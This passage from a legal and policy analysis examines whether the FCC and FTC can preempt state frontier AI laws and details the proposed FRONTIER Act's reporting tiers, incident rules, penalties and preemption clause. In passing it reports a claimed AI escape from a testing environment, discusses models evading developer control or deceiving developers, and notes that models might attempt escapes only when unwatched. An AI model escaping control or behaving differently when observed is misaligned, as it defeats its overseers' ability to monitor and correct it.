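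The point about startups is somewhat persuasive against state AI law in general, but much less so against the three frontier laws, because their heavier duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

INCOMPAS (2025), a trade association for telecommunications companies, urged the FCC to use its authority under Section 253. According to Broadband Breakfast's *State Attorneys General to FCC* (2026), INCOMPAS wanted the inquiry to cover state restrictions on how companies use AI to manage networks, prevent fraud and automate permit applications. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce also supported the inquiry and pointed to AI tools that find and repair network faults.

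These examples are sensible, because a carrier that could not use modern fraud detection might struggle to run its network. But INCOMPAS also told the FCC that the preemption it wanted was "targeted in that it does not regulate AI models writ large". A reporting standard for AI developers would regulate AI models, whether or not a telephone company used them. The strongest argument for the FCC's inquiry therefore does little to support the standard in the executive order.

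### Whether Section 253 reaches AI laws

Section 253(a) of the Communications Act bars state and local requirements that prohibit any entity from providing a telecommunications service, or have that effect. The Act defines telecommunications as sending information of the user's choosing between points the user specifies, without changing its form or content. A phone call fits this definition because the network delivers the caller's words as spoken, but a chatbot falls outside it because it generates new content in response to a question.

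The act has a separate category, information services, for businesses that offer a capability to generate, store, process or retrieve information "via telecommunications". Attorneys general from 22 states and the District of Columbia argued in *Reply Comments of the States* (2025) that AI is a classic information service and so falls outside Section 253. The group included the Republican attorneys general of Tennessee and Utah.

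Public Knowledge goes further and doubts that AI is an information service. Chatbots reach users over broadband, which the courts now treat as an information service and not as telecommunications, so it argues that nobody delivers AI "via telecommunications". The argument is clever but probably too broad, because it would also exclude Netflix and Amazon. The attorneys general quote a 2025 decision by the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit, which said that everyone agrees such companies offer information services. Their simpler position is safer, and the FCC loses the argument over Section 253 under either position.

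The FCC could still argue that a state AI law indirectly prevents another company from offering telecommunications. If a state banned telephone companies from using AI to route calls or block fraud, and they could no longer run a competitive network as a result, the FCC would have a plausible case for preemption. The attorneys general point out that the FCC's own test is whether a state rule "materially" inhibits a company's ability to compete. They add that the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, requires an actual or effective prohibition, not just the possibility of one.

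SB 53 falls far short of that threshold. It requires the developer of a very large model to publish a safety framework and report incidents, but it does not stop a carrier from using the model. A carrier might pay slightly more for AI if developers passed on their compliance costs, but if that were enough for preemption, Section 253 would also override state taxes on ordinary goods that carriers buy, such as office furniture.

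The FCC might try to get around this problem with its rule on commingled facilities. It has held that Section 253 protects infrastructure that carries both telecommunications and other services, and it asked about such infrastructure in the inquiry. Under the rule, a city cannot block a fiber line just because the line carries internet traffic as well as phone calls. This makes sense because blocking the line would block the calls too. But California could enforce SB 53 against an AI developer without affecting phone service, and the rule does not give the FCC authority over every business that sends data through the line.

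The attorneys general also objected that nobody had fair notice of what was at stake, because the FCC had not defined AI or explained which state laws it might preempt. This is a good argument against any sweeping ruling based on the inquiry. They also warned that the FCC could stop a state court from disciplining a lawyer for filing a brief full of invented citations. That is less convincing, because the FCC had asked about laws that prohibit telecommunications service, and disciplining a lawyer does not do that. The FCC could fix the lack of notice by opening a new proceeding with definitions and a proposed rule, but it would still need the authority to preempt state laws.

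A more basic problem is that Section 253 allows the FCC to remove state barriers but does not say that the agency may impose new duties on whoever benefits from their removal. Even if a court somehow decided that SB 53 prohibited telecommunications service, the FCC could use Section 253 only to displace SB 53. It would need some other power to make Anthropic or OpenAI file reports. The most likely use of Section 253 would thus resemble the failed moratorium on a smaller scale, displacing state law without putting a federal standard in its place.

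### Whether the FCC has any other power

The FCC runs reporting systems for the companies it regulates. Telephone carriers, for example, must report major network outages. That experience might make the FCC quite good at collecting reports of AI incidents. But it can require outage reports because Congress put carriers under its jurisdiction, and no statute has done the same for AI developers.

In the wireline inquiry, the FCC also cited its general rulemaking powers and Section 201(b), which prohibits unjust and unreasonable practices in telecommunications services. It cited them to support rules on permits and fees, not for rules on AI. Like Section 253, Section 201(b) concerns telecommunications services, and training a model is not one. The general powers let the FCC write rules to carry out the Communications Act, but not extend the Act to new industries.

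Another possible source of authority is Section 706 of the Telecommunications Act of 1996, now 47 U.S.C. § 1302. It requires the FCC to act if companies are not bringing advanced telecommunications (in practice, broadband) to all Americans quickly enough. During Trump's first term, the FCC decided that this section stated a policy and gave the agency no new powers. Public Knowledge notes that the FCC could reverse that reading, but would then have to explain how safety reports from AI developers would help bring broadband to more Americans.

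That leaves ancillary authority, which courts have inferred from the Communications Act's broad purposes. It lets the FCC regulate a subject that Congress did not expressly assign to it if the subject falls within the FCC's general jurisdiction over communications and the regulation is reasonably ancillary to a duty that Congress did assign. Carr has a favorable precedent in internet telephone service. According to Public Knowledge, the FCC has used ancillary authority to preempt state regulation of these services without formally classifying them as telecommunications. But the precedent may not extend to AI, because an internet call does much the same job as an ordinary phone call and often connects to one.

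*American Library Association v. FCC* (2005) shows the limit of this authority. The FCC had ordered manufacturers to build digital televisions that recognized a "broadcast flag", a code meant to limit the copying and sharing of programs. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, struck down the rule because it governed what the device did after the broadcast arrived. The FCC's general jurisdiction covered the transmission but not everything that happened before or after it. Most of what a frontier reporting standard would cover, such as training a model, testing it for dangerous abilities and protecting its weights, happens before any user sends a message over a network.

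The FCC has also tried to preempt states in a field it had declined to regulate. In 2018 it classified broadband as an information service, which removed most of its power over internet providers. It also barred states from adopting net neutrality rules, which require providers to treat internet traffic equally. The D.C. Circuit upheld most of that order in *Mozilla v. FCC* (2019) but threw out the blanket preemption of state law. The court held that where the FCC lacks authority to regulate, it "equally lacks the power to preempt state law".

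Carr's position on AI would be weaker than the FCC's was in *Mozilla*. The FCC had at least regulated broadband before 2018, and broadband providers own communications networks. It has never regulated AI developers. A federal policy of light regulation would not give the FCC the authority it lacks, since the agency relied on a similar policy in that case and lost.

The FCC once had a better chance of winning disputes over unclear statutes. Under the *Chevron* doctrine, courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law, and in *City of Arlington v. FCC* (2013) the Supreme Court applied that rule even to an agency's reading of the limits on its own jurisdiction. The Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Judges may still consider the agency's view, but they must decide for themselves what the statute means. In January 2025 the Sixth Circuit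 applied the new approach to the FCC and held, contrary to the agency's view, that broadband is an information service.

A court would therefore not defer to an FCC claim that "telecommunications service" is flexible enough to include AI. The attorneys general add that courts expect clear language from Congress before letting an agency decide a question of major national importance or shift the usual balance between federal and state power. Those doctrines would help the states in a close case, but a court could probably rule for the states on the statutory definitions alone.

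Opposition also came from within the FCC. In September 2025, before Trump signed the executive order, Commissioner Gomez (2025), in *Statement of Commissioner Anna M. Gomez*, called the agency's authority over state AI laws "dubious at best, particularly after recent court decisions" and warned against using the FCC to revive a "failed congressional effort". In February 2026, Commissioner Olivia Trusty argued that fragmented state AI rules threaten American competitiveness and the building of networks, according to Mondaq's *Emerging Federal AI Strategy*. Her argument supports national rules but doesn't address Gomez's point about who has the power to write them.

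Public Knowledge concludes that the FCC cannot preempt state AI laws, though it cautions that the current Supreme Court has often sided with the administration against precedent. The outcome is therefore uncertain, but the FCC would have to win several separate arguments to impose a binding standard, and existing cases are against it on nearly all of them. It could more safely publish a voluntary reporting template, but that would not displace a state law that every large developer must follow.

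### The FTC's theory of deceptive outputs

The FTC has a stronger claim to authority over AI companies than the FCC, because Section 5 of the FTC Act covers deceptive practices in most industries. The executive order required the FTC to explain when that section preempts state laws that require changes to a model's "truthful outputs". On 1 July 2026, almost four months late, the FTC proposed a policy statement on the subject.

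The argument begins with the ordinary law of deception, under which a company deceives consumers if it misleads reasonable people, by what it says or leaves out, in a way that harms them. The FTC would apply this to a company that steers a model's outputs towards an objective it has not disclosed. Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants by predicted performance. To comply with a state discrimination law, it adjusts the rankings so that applicants from different groups have more similar chances of reaching an interview. An employer who doesn't know about the adjustment may think the rankings reflect predicted performance alone. Under the proposal, the company could be liable for deception even though it was following state law. PYMNTS's *FTC Proposal Puts AI Developers at Center of State-Federal Regulatory Conflict* (2026) describes this as a growing legal risk for developers.

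If a state requires the adjustment and federal law forbids it, a company cannot obey both, so federal law preempts the state law. The executive order used Colorado's original AI law as its example, claiming that the law's ban on algorithmic discrimination might "force AI models to produce false results".

The FTC's theory depends on the steering being secret. If the software company told employers that it adjusts its rankings and why, it would comply with the state law without deceiving anyone. There would then be no conflict unless the state also prohibited the disclosure. The FTC could instead argue that the state law is an obstacle to a federal goal of accurate AI, but Section 5 protects people from being misled and does not require every product to be as accurate as possible.

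The "truthful" output of a ranking system is also hard to define. A model trained on past hiring decisions may reproduce the prejudices of the people who made them. Its unadjusted ranking is a prediction based on that data, and adjusting it could make it more or less accurate.

Before the FTC published its proposal, Jung (2026), a lawyer at the technology policy group TechFreedom, raised further objections in *The FTC's AI Preemption Authority is Limited*. Jung argued that no state law then in effect required models to lie or mislead users. Section 5 has no preemption clause and leaves room for every state's consumer protection laws. Its wording is also so general that a court would struggle to find in it a clear intention to override state AI laws. Jung concluded that the FTC would need to issue a formal rule, through procedures more demanding than most agencies follow. A policy statement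 only explains how the FTC intends to use its existing powers, so a judge would not have to accept the agency's view of preemption.

The main example has also become weaker, because Colorado replaced its original law in May 2026 with one that takes effect in January 2027. According to Legal 500, the new law's requirements include technical documentation, notices to consumers, correction of inaccurate personal data and human review of some decisions. A company can meet all of these requirements without making a model's answers less truthful.

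The FTC took comments until 31 July and still listed the statement as proposed in mid-October, according to Legal 500. Even the draft may lead companies to disclose more about how they adjust their models, because adding a sentence to the product documentation costs much less than a federal investigation. More disclosure would be useful, although the plan was meant to reduce the burden of state regulation.

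The proposal poses little threat to the state frontier laws, because those laws don't require models to give particular answers. If a developer had its model give vague answers to questions about making pathogens, a user could complain that the model had hidden true information. But SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they reduce catastrophic risks, so complying would make a charge of secret steering harder to prove.

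### Disclosure as compelled speech

The First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech as well as to restrict it, and it protects companies as well as people. Executive Order 14365 directs Commerce to list state laws that may violate the First Amendment by requiring AI companies to disclose or report information. It also directs the FCC to consider its own disclosure requirement. These instructions are consistent only if some disclosure duties are constitutional and the FCC keeps to those. The First Amendment binds the federal government as much as the states, so moving an unconstitutional duty from California law to federal law would not make it constitutional.

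Courts have been fairly tolerant of rules that make businesses disclose plain facts about what they sell. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Supreme Court allowed a state to require "purely factual and uncontroversial" information in a lawyer's advertising, as long as the requirement was reasonably related to preventing deception and not unduly burdensome. Courts have since extended that approach to some other commercial disclosures, but they have been stricter when a law makes a company give an opinion on a disputed subject.

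Two 2024 Ninth Circuit decisions show why AI developers might have a case. In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, the court blocked parts of a California law that required large social media companies to report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and disinformation. In *NetChoice v. Bonta*, it upheld an injunction against a requirement that online businesses assess and report the risk that their services would expose children to harmful material. The court saw both reporting requirements as making companies express views on contested questions about speech.

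Some frontier reporting duties look much safer than others under these cases. A model's release date and the theft of its weights are plain facts. A safety framework is harder to classify because the developer must explain where it thinks a capability becomes catastrophic and why its safeguards are adequate, and experts disagree about both. A state could reply that the developer is describing its own product and practices, and that the risk of a bioweapon is quite different from a political dispute over hate speech. This seems a good answer, but the Ninth Circuit's decisions leave enough doubt for a developer to bring a serious case.

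A federal standard could avoid some of this risk by requiring only basic facts or by keeping the reports confidential. But if either kind of standard also preempted the state laws, the public would lose the frameworks and risk summaries it can now read. If the FCC instead copied SB 53's duties to publish them, a developer could challenge those duties with the same arguments the administration had encouraged against California.

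A lawsuit over another California law already raises some of these questions. In December 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued to block AB 2013, which covers the disclosure of training data. It argued that the law compels speech, takes its trade secrets without compensation and is too vague. In March 2026 a federal district judge declined to block the law while the case proceeded. That preliminary decision did not settle whether AB 2013 is constitutional.

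A win for xAI would not necessarily invalidate SB 53, which lets developers redact trade secrets and requires different information. But if an appeals court held that requiring a summary of training data compels speech, the reasoning would apply equally to a federal rule that required the same summary. Congress could give the FCC the authority over AI developers that it lacks today, but it could not exempt the resulting standard from the First Amendment.

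## What the FRONTIER Act would make developers report

The FRONTIER Act would give the Commerce Department the authority over AI developers that the FCC lacks. A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would write the detailed rules, receive reports and keep a register of developers. In the introduced text listed on LegiScan, section 2 defines terms, section 3 grants rulemaking powers and section 4 sets out the reporting duties. Much of section 4 follows California's SB 53, but the bill classifies developers differently, makes more incidents reportable and sets penalties by the day.

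### Three tiers of developer

The lowest tier covers any company, whatever its revenue, that has trained or begun to train a frontier model. The computation threshold, more than 10^26 operations, is the same as in the state laws. These frontier developers would have to publish a transparency report with each new model and report critical safety incidents.

A company would become a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous 36 months. It would then also have to publish a frontier AI framework, send regular summaries of the risks from models it uses internally, register with the Commerce Department and hire an outside auditor every year. The very large tier starts at more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending over the same period. Companies in this tier would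 also have to hire an independent verification organization to judge whether their safety measures are adequate. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* (2026), an analysis from the Canary Institute, estimates that about five companies fall in this tier.

A company's tier can change on the first day of any month, when the 36-month window moves forward. Spending counts regardless of how the company accounts for it, so a developer can't drop a tier by recording the cost of a training run as an asset instead of an expense.

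The federal tests and the states' $500 million revenue threshold each cover some companies that the other misses. A company with $60 million in revenue and $2 billion in AI spending would be a large developer under the bill but not under the state laws. A company that earns $600 million a year, has trained one frontier model and has spent $400 million on AI in three years would qualify only under the state laws. California requires that company to publish a framework, but the FRONTIER Act would not.

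The affiliate rule is meant to count a whole corporate group together. But the bill defines an affiliate by control "through an intermediary", so read literally, a parent company that owned a developer directly would not be an affiliate, and its revenue would not count. This is probably a drafting error, though a company near a threshold would have a reason to rely on it.

### Catastrophic risks and critical safety incidents

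Under the bill, a catastrophic risk must be a foreseeable and material risk from a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a frontier model. Because this covers development and storage, a model can pose a catastrophic risk before anyone outside the company has used it. The harm threshold is the same as in the state laws: more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.

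The words "single incident" exclude some very large harms. If an unsupervised AI agent stole $2 million from each of a thousand companies, the $2 billion in losses would meet the definition only if a court treated the thefts as one incident.

The incident must also take one of three forms, which closely follow the state laws. The model must help with a weapon, carry out a cyberattack or certain crimes without meaningful human oversight, or evade the control of its developer or user. The weapons clause is broader than the state version because it includes cyber weapons and covers any help that is not publicly available, while the states require expert-level help and do not mention cyber weapons. If a criminal used a model to write malware that shut down hospitals and seriously injured 60 patients, the state definitions might not apply, because they cover cyberattacks only when the model acts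 without meaningful human oversight. The federal definition could apply because the model helped build a cyber weapon.

Like the state laws, the bill excludes risks from information available elsewhere in similar form. The other source can't be another foundation model, so a developer could cite a textbook but not a rival's chatbot. The definition also excludes lawful federal government activity, and harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. Damage to intangible property counts towards the $1 billion.

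The bill lists four kinds of critical safety incident: unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, including changing or stealing them; harm from a catastrophic risk; loss of control of the model; and the model deceiving its developer, which the bill defines much as the state laws do. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* points out that only the second requires harm. This is a large change from the state laws, under which a developer does not have to report stolen weights or loss of control until someone is hurt.

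The definition of a critical safety incident sets no minimum level of seriousness for unauthorized access. An engineer who opened a weights file without permission and closed it again would cause such an incident. Section 3 lets the Under Secretary set formats and procedures for reports, but it does not expressly authorize exemptions for trivial cases.

"Loss of control" has the opposite problem, because the bill does not define it and a developer could read it narrowly. In the week the bill was introduced, Rep. Erin Houchin, a Republican cosponsor, said that an advanced AI system had just broken out of its developer's testing environment, and she called this the kind of incident that "shouldn't stay behind closed doors" (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). The Canary Institute's analysis reads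 "loss of control" as covering every such escape, although its author is not a lawyer and wants Congress to write that reading into the definition. A developer might answer that it never lost control of a model that its staff were watching and could have switched off. Little in the bill would help a court choose between these readings.

Even under the broad reading, the number of reported escapes would be hard to interpret. The same analysis warns that the number could fall either because developers had trained models not to attempt escapes or because the models had learned to attempt them only when nobody was watching.

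### How each report would reach its readers

The table shows who would file each document and who could read it.

| Document | Who files | When | Who can read it | What the developer may withhold or delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI framework | Large and very large developers | Within a year of enactment or 90 days after first qualifying as large, whichever is later | The public | Redactions, with the full text going to the Under Secretary |
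| Transparency report | All frontier developers | Before or at the release of a new or substantially modified model | The public | Redactions; publication can wait if the release is confidential for security reasons |
| Incident report | All frontier developers | Within 72 hours; within 24 hours to law enforcement if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The Under Secretary's staff and state attorneys general who opt in | No redaction provision, because the report is confidential |
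| Summary of risks from internal use | Large and very large developers | Every three months, or on another schedule the Under Secretary accepts | The Under Secretary's staff and state attorneys general who opt in | No redaction provision, because the summary is confidential |
| Registration statement | Large and very large developers | Same starting date as the framework; renewed every year | Commerce; the public gets a list of registered developers | Commerce leaves contact information off the public list |

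As under the state laws, a large developer would have to follow its own framework. It would also have to review the framework at least once a year. The framework would have to cover nine subjects, most of which are also in the state laws. The bill does not separately list two of the states' subjects: the safeguards a developer applies when a model crosses a risk threshold, and how it handles risks from models its own staff use. It comes close to covering both, because the developer would have to explain how it reviews its "mitigation" before deciding whether to release a model or use it internally.

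Commerce could fill these gaps. The Under Secretary must issue minimum requirements for frameworks within 180 days of enactment and review them every year. In *Congress Should Do Something*, an Institute for Law & AI essay on the June draft, Bullock (2026) explains why this power might matter. He points out that xAI complies with California's law by publishing a minimal framework that describes its practices in general terms, and argues that California has no realistic way to demand more. A federal rule could require every framework to name the tests a developer uses for bioweapons risk and the result that would trigger extra safeguards. It is less clear that the rule could set that result, because the bill calls for information about how a developer makes its decisions.

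The minimum requirements may also be hard to enforce. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office says that frameworks must conform to them. But the subsection that requires a framework does not mention the Under Secretary's rules, and the penalties in section 4 apply only to violations of that section. A court would probably read the two sections together, but Congress could remove the doubt by adding one sentence.

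**Redactions.** Developers could redact what they publish on the grounds that the state laws allow, and also to protect their "risk-prevention mechanisms". The framework is largely a description of how a developer prevents risks, so this added ground could cover much of it. A company might redact the account of its safeguards and argue that the bill allowed it.

As under the state laws, the developer would have to justify each redaction, but it would also have to send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy. The Under Secretary may set standards for the justifications, but section 4 has no procedure for challenging a redaction, unlike section 5, which has one for the reports of independent verification organizations.

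The transparency report has much the same contents as its state counterpart. It must describe any catastrophic-risk assessments the developer made under its framework. Developers in the lowest tier don't need a framework, so they may have no assessments to report, even if their model is as capable as a larger company's.

A developer does not have to publish the report if it shares a model with outsiders mainly to develop or test the model. It may also delay publication if a deployment is subject to confidentiality obligations "for reasons of security or national security". In that case, the developer must give the report to the Under Secretary by the time of the confidential deployment, and publish it when it first deploys the model without those obligations.

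This is reasonable for a model built for an intelligence agency. But the exception also covers non-government customers and has no time limit. A developer could supply hundreds of banks with a model that finds flaws in software, keep the arrangement confidential for security reasons, and publish nothing about the model for years.

**Incident reports.** The 72 hours would begin when a developer "learns facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred, so it couldn't wait to finish investigating. The report would have to give the date, explain why the event qualifies, and state whether it involved internal use of a model. The Under Secretary could require more by regulation, and the developer could amend the report as it learned more. Members of the public, including employees, could use the same confidential channel, but the Under Secretary would have to review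 developers' reports and not theirs.

The Act leaves unclear whether developers must report life-threatening incidents to Commerce. A developer must tell a law enforcement agency within 24 hours of discovering such an incident. The 72-hour duty to inform Commerce applies "except as provided" in the 24-hour rule, so a developer that has told law enforcement could argue that it need not report to Commerce at all. That reading would keep some of the worst incidents from the office that Congress had set up to receive them.

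Commerce would also have few ways to check what it received. The Canary Institute objects that the bill gives the Under Secretary no power to subpoena witnesses or demand documents after an incident. It contrasts this with aviation, where a confidential system collects reports and the National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes with subpoena power. The Justice Department could seek documents by suing a developer, but it would first need enough evidence to sue.

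Within Commerce, only staff with a specific need to know could see incident reports. But the bill does not specifically exempt these reports from the Freedom of Information Act, the federal public records law, although it does exempt material from independent verification. If a journalist requested an incident report, Commerce could withhold it only under the law's general exemptions, such as the one for confidential business information. Starting no later than 1 January 2028, the Under Secretary would send Congress and the President an annual report with anonymized, aggregated information about incidents. The bill does not require anyone to publish that report.

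**Summaries of internal use.** Every three months, as under the state laws, a large developer would normally send the Under Secretary a summary of catastrophic risks from internal use of its models. The bill doesn't specify what the summary must contain. Trahan's office describes a broader duty to report catastrophic risks from a developer's models, including from internal use. The bill creates a channel for broader reports but requires only the summaries of internal use.

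**Registration.** A large developer could not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model unless it had a current statement on file and had paid a fee. The statement would give its business names, offices and contacts. A privately held company would also have to list everyone who owns at least 5% of it, or did in the past five years. For a publicly traded company, the threshold would be 50%. The Under Secretary would publish a list of registered developers, but the bill does not clearly require the list to include their owners. A developer that failed to register, filed false information or did not pay on time would owe $10,000 a day.

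### The role of state attorneys general

State attorneys general could opt in to receive incident reports and summaries of internal use. Those who opted in could also sue a developer for violating section 4, seeking civil penalties and a court order to comply. This would let states help enforce the federal standard even if they lost the power to enforce their own, and they could sue even if the Justice Department did not want to.

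The Justice Department could still take over enforcement from a state. A state must send its complaint to the U.S. attorney general and the Under Secretary before it sues, or at the same time if earlier notice is not feasible. It cannot sue over violations that are already the subject of a federal suit. If the federal government sues after the state does, the court must pause the state's case, which can resume only if the federal case ends without a binding decision on the merits. Even a weak settlement would probably prevent the state's case from resuming if a court entered it as a final judgment.

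States might also have trouble opting in. Under section 4, they do so "pursuant to the regulations" that the Under Secretary issues, but section 3 provides only that the Under Secretary "may" issue them. An Under Secretary who disliked state enforcement could decline to issue them. A state might argue that it can opt in without regulations, but Congress could settle the matter by requiring the Under Secretary to issue them.

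### A worked example of a late report

Suppose a developer has trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations. Over the past 36 months, it has earned $60 million in revenue and spent $2 billion on AI development. It exceeds both the $50 million and the $1 billion thresholds, so it is a large frontier developer, but it falls well short of both thresholds for the very large tier.

At 9 a.m. on a Monday, its security team finds records showing that an intruder has copied the model's weights. The theft is a critical safety incident, even though nobody has used the stolen model. Assuming the theft poses no imminent risk to anyone's life, the company has 72 hours to report it, until 9 a.m. on Thursday. It reports ten days late.

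The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and each day that a violation continues is a separate violation. The maximum for the ten-day delay is therefore $10 million. A court that counted part of a day as a full day could reach $11 million, because the delay spans eleven calendar dates. A judge could also impose much less.

The maximum penalty of $10 million is a sixth of this company's revenue over three years, but 0.5% of its AI spending. For a company in the very large tier, it would be less than 0.2% of three years' revenue. A developer in the lowest tier would face the same maximum, whereas the penalties in the state frontier laws apply only to large developers.

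A daily penalty gives a company that has missed its deadline a reason to report quickly, but it could discourage reporting by one that has hidden a theft for a long time. After a year, the maximum penalty would be $365 million, with no guaranteed reduction for coming forward. Aviation regulators usually waive discipline for people who promptly report a near miss, according to the Canary Institute's analysis. Congress could offer developers similar leniency for promptly reporting incidents that caused no harm.

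### Weaknesses in the thresholds, start dates and rule on false statements

The Under Secretary could raise the thresholds for computation, revenue and spending but could not lower them. Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation who supports the bill, considers the bar on lowering them a mistake because better training methods may produce the same abilities with fewer operations. If a new method cut the computation needed by two thirds, a developer could use about 0.67 × 10^26 operations to match a model that had taken 2 × 10^26. The new model would be as dangerous as the old one, but the developer would have no duties under the bill unless it had another model above the threshold.

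The one-way rule protects smaller companies from an agency that keeps expanding its reach, and Congress could still lower the threshold. But the bill also requires the Under Secretary to set each threshold at the level that best captures the models and developers that present catastrophic risk. If the evidence supported a lower threshold, the one-way rule would prevent the Under Secretary from adopting it. King suggests allowing changes in both directions and letting a model also qualify through high scores on tests of dangerous abilities.

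King would also put a company in the very large tier if it passed either the revenue or the spending threshold, since a research company could spend more than $10 billion before it sold anything. The large tier has the same problem. A developer with $5 billion in spending and no revenue would have to report incidents and publish transparency reports, but it would not have to publish a framework, summarize internal risks or register. The last three duties are most useful for a company that doesn't release its models.

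The start dates would delay much of the information. Frameworks and registration would begin a year after enactment at the earliest. Incident reports and quarterly summaries each depend on a separate channel that the Under Secretary would have 180 days to create. Only the transparency report has no explicit delay. New offices often start late, and the Canary Institute's analysis notes that the bill provides no money for this one. If the act displaced state reporting duties on the day it took effect, developers could go months without having to report incidents to any government office.

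The exception for good-faith statements probably has little effect, though it looks like a serious loophole. The Act bars developers from "knowingly" making an inaccurate statement or conveying a false impression in a transparency report. The exception covers statements that were both reasonable and made in good faith. A company that honestly reports the result of a badly designed test has not knowingly made an inaccurate statement, so it doesn't need the exception. If it knows that the model failed the test and reports that it passed, it can hardly claim good faith. The exception might help a developer that deliberately described a vulnerability vaguely to avoid helping attackers.

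The larger weakness is that the prohibition covers only transparency reports. A misleading framework, blog post or interview would not violate it, while the state laws appear to cover all three. Commerce would have some protection against lies in confidential reports, because a general federal statute makes it a crime to knowingly make a materially false statement to an agency. That statute would not protect members of the public who rely on a misleading framework.

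### What changed from the June draft

The June draft had two tiers, both based on revenue. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, a company had to earn more than $50 million to count as a frontier developer. Heavier duties applied above $500 million, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* of the draft from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. A well-funded laboratory with nothing to sell could therefore have trained frontier models without reporting anything. The Canary Institute gave the example of Safe Superintelligence, a $32 billion company whose website it estimated at about 320 words. The FRONTIER Act would require such a company to at least publish transparency reports and report incidents once it trained a model above the computation threshold.

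The draft gave developers 15 days to report an incident, with the same 24-hour limit for imminent danger. The company in the worked example reported the theft after 13 days, which would have met the draft's deadline. Under the July bill, it could owe $10 million. The draft already included the $1 million daily maximum and the right of state attorneys general to opt in.

The sponsors also changed what developers would report and to whom. The draft already covered theft and loss of control without requiring harm, but it did not cover a model that deceived its developer. It also had no registration system. The July bill defines catastrophic risk more narrowly than the draft, which did not limit it to a single incident. Under the draft, developers would have sent incident reports to the director of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an existing Commerce office that tests AI models. The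 draft authorized $100 million a year for the center from 2027 to 2029. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) says the draft's transparency and audit sections would have expired after three years, whereas the reporting duties in the July bill have no expiry date.

Bullock notes that the draft would have let Commerce set the "form, manner, and minimum quality" of both frameworks and the reports that accompany new models. The FRONTIER Act goes further on frameworks by requiring minimum standards within 180 days. For transparency reports, it mentions only "approaches, formats, and procedures", and a developer could argue that this does not include quality.

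The July bill dropped the draft's protection for whistleblowers. The Canary Institute considered this protection the best-designed part of the draft. Bullock thought it added little because it covered only reports of violations of federal law, which state laws in California and elsewhere already protected. He wanted it to also cover reports of serious dangers that broke no law. Without the protection, an employee who knew that the company had hidden a theft of model weights could tell the Under Secretary through the new reporting channel, but nothing in the bill would stop the company from firing the employee for doing so.

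## Which state duties the federal bills would displace

The FRONTIER Act would create a federal reporting system and, in return, stop states from running their own. Section 9 of the bill as introduced sets the terms, though parts of its wording do not match the sponsors' description of it. Trahan's November plan would replace that section with floor preemption.

### The three subjects and the savings clause

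Under section 9, in the text listed on LegiScan, no state or local government may "adopt or enforce" a requirement that "imposes new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" in three subject areas:

- what a developer tells a state, the public or anyone else about how it manages catastrophic risks, how its models perform in tests for those risks, and features of a model that bear on them;
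- outside audits and verification of a developer's work on catastrophic risks, including any registration or approval that a state makes a condition of developing or releasing a model;
- a developer's reports to government about safety or security incidents involving an AI model, or about other events that bear on a model's potential to cause catastrophic harm.

An AI developer is any entity that builds, trains or owns an AI model, whether for its own use or someone else's, unless it only deploys the model. This definition has no computation threshold.

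The savings clause protects four kinds of state law. States could still enforce generally applicable laws that do not target AI developers, which probably include most of the law on injuries. They could regulate how companies and individuals deploy or use AI, such as through consumer protection or civil rights law, as long as they put no substantive obligations on developers about how models are developed, trained, evaluated or released. They could protect minors from harm caused by the use of AI. They could also set rules for how their own agencies buy and use AI.

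Preemption bills often use the phrase "generally applicable." In a separate commentary on earlier proposals, Bullock found that experts agree on very little about what it means for AI, except that such a law does not single AI out. The three state frontier laws plainly target AI developers, so this exception would not cover them.

Rep. Lori Trahan's office said section 9 matches preemption to "the governance functions the Act occupies" and named SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as examples of the laws it targets. Bullock had called a similar trade a very reasonable compromise when he criticized the June draft. Under that compromise, states would give up their laws on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reporting, and Congress would replace them with strong federal versions. But the state duties that section 9 would displace do not exactly match the federal duties in the rest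 of the bill.

### How the main state duties would fare

The table applies section 9 to the main duties in the three frontier laws and to California's two other disclosure laws. This assumes that section 9 applies to laws already in force, which is open to dispute.

| State duty | States | Effect of section 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a frontier AI framework | All three | Falls |
| Follow one's own framework | All three | Doubtful |
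| Publish risk assessments with a new model | All three | Falls |
| Publish basic facts about a new model | All three | Probably survives |
| Report critical safety incidents | All three | Falls |
| Send the state summaries of risks from internal use | All three | Falls |
| Make no misleading statements about catastrophic risk | All three | Probably falls |
| Hire an independent auditor every year | Illinois | Falls |
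| Register and pay a share of the regulator's costs | New York, Illinois | Probably falls |
| Protect whistleblowers and run an anonymous reporting channel | California, Illinois | Survives |
| Document training data (AB 2013) and mark AI-generated content (SB 942) | California | Survives |

It is unclear whether Section 9 would displace the duty to follow one's own framework. The section covers the disclosure of a developer's risk practices, while a rule that a company must keep its promises governs conduct. But California's duty applies to the framework that SB 53 requires, so if the state could no longer require that document, the duty would have no framework to apply to. California could amend its law to make developers comply with their federal frameworks instead, but a developer would then argue that the amendment was a new obligation "with respect to" disclosure. Losing the state duty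 would matter less because the bill has its own duty to comply and would let state attorneys general who opt in enforce it.

Section 9 would displace only part of California's transparency report requirement, because it covers facts about a model only if disclosing them relates to catastrophic risk. California could no longer require a summary of a model's bioweapons tests, but it could arguably still require the developer to list the languages the model supports.

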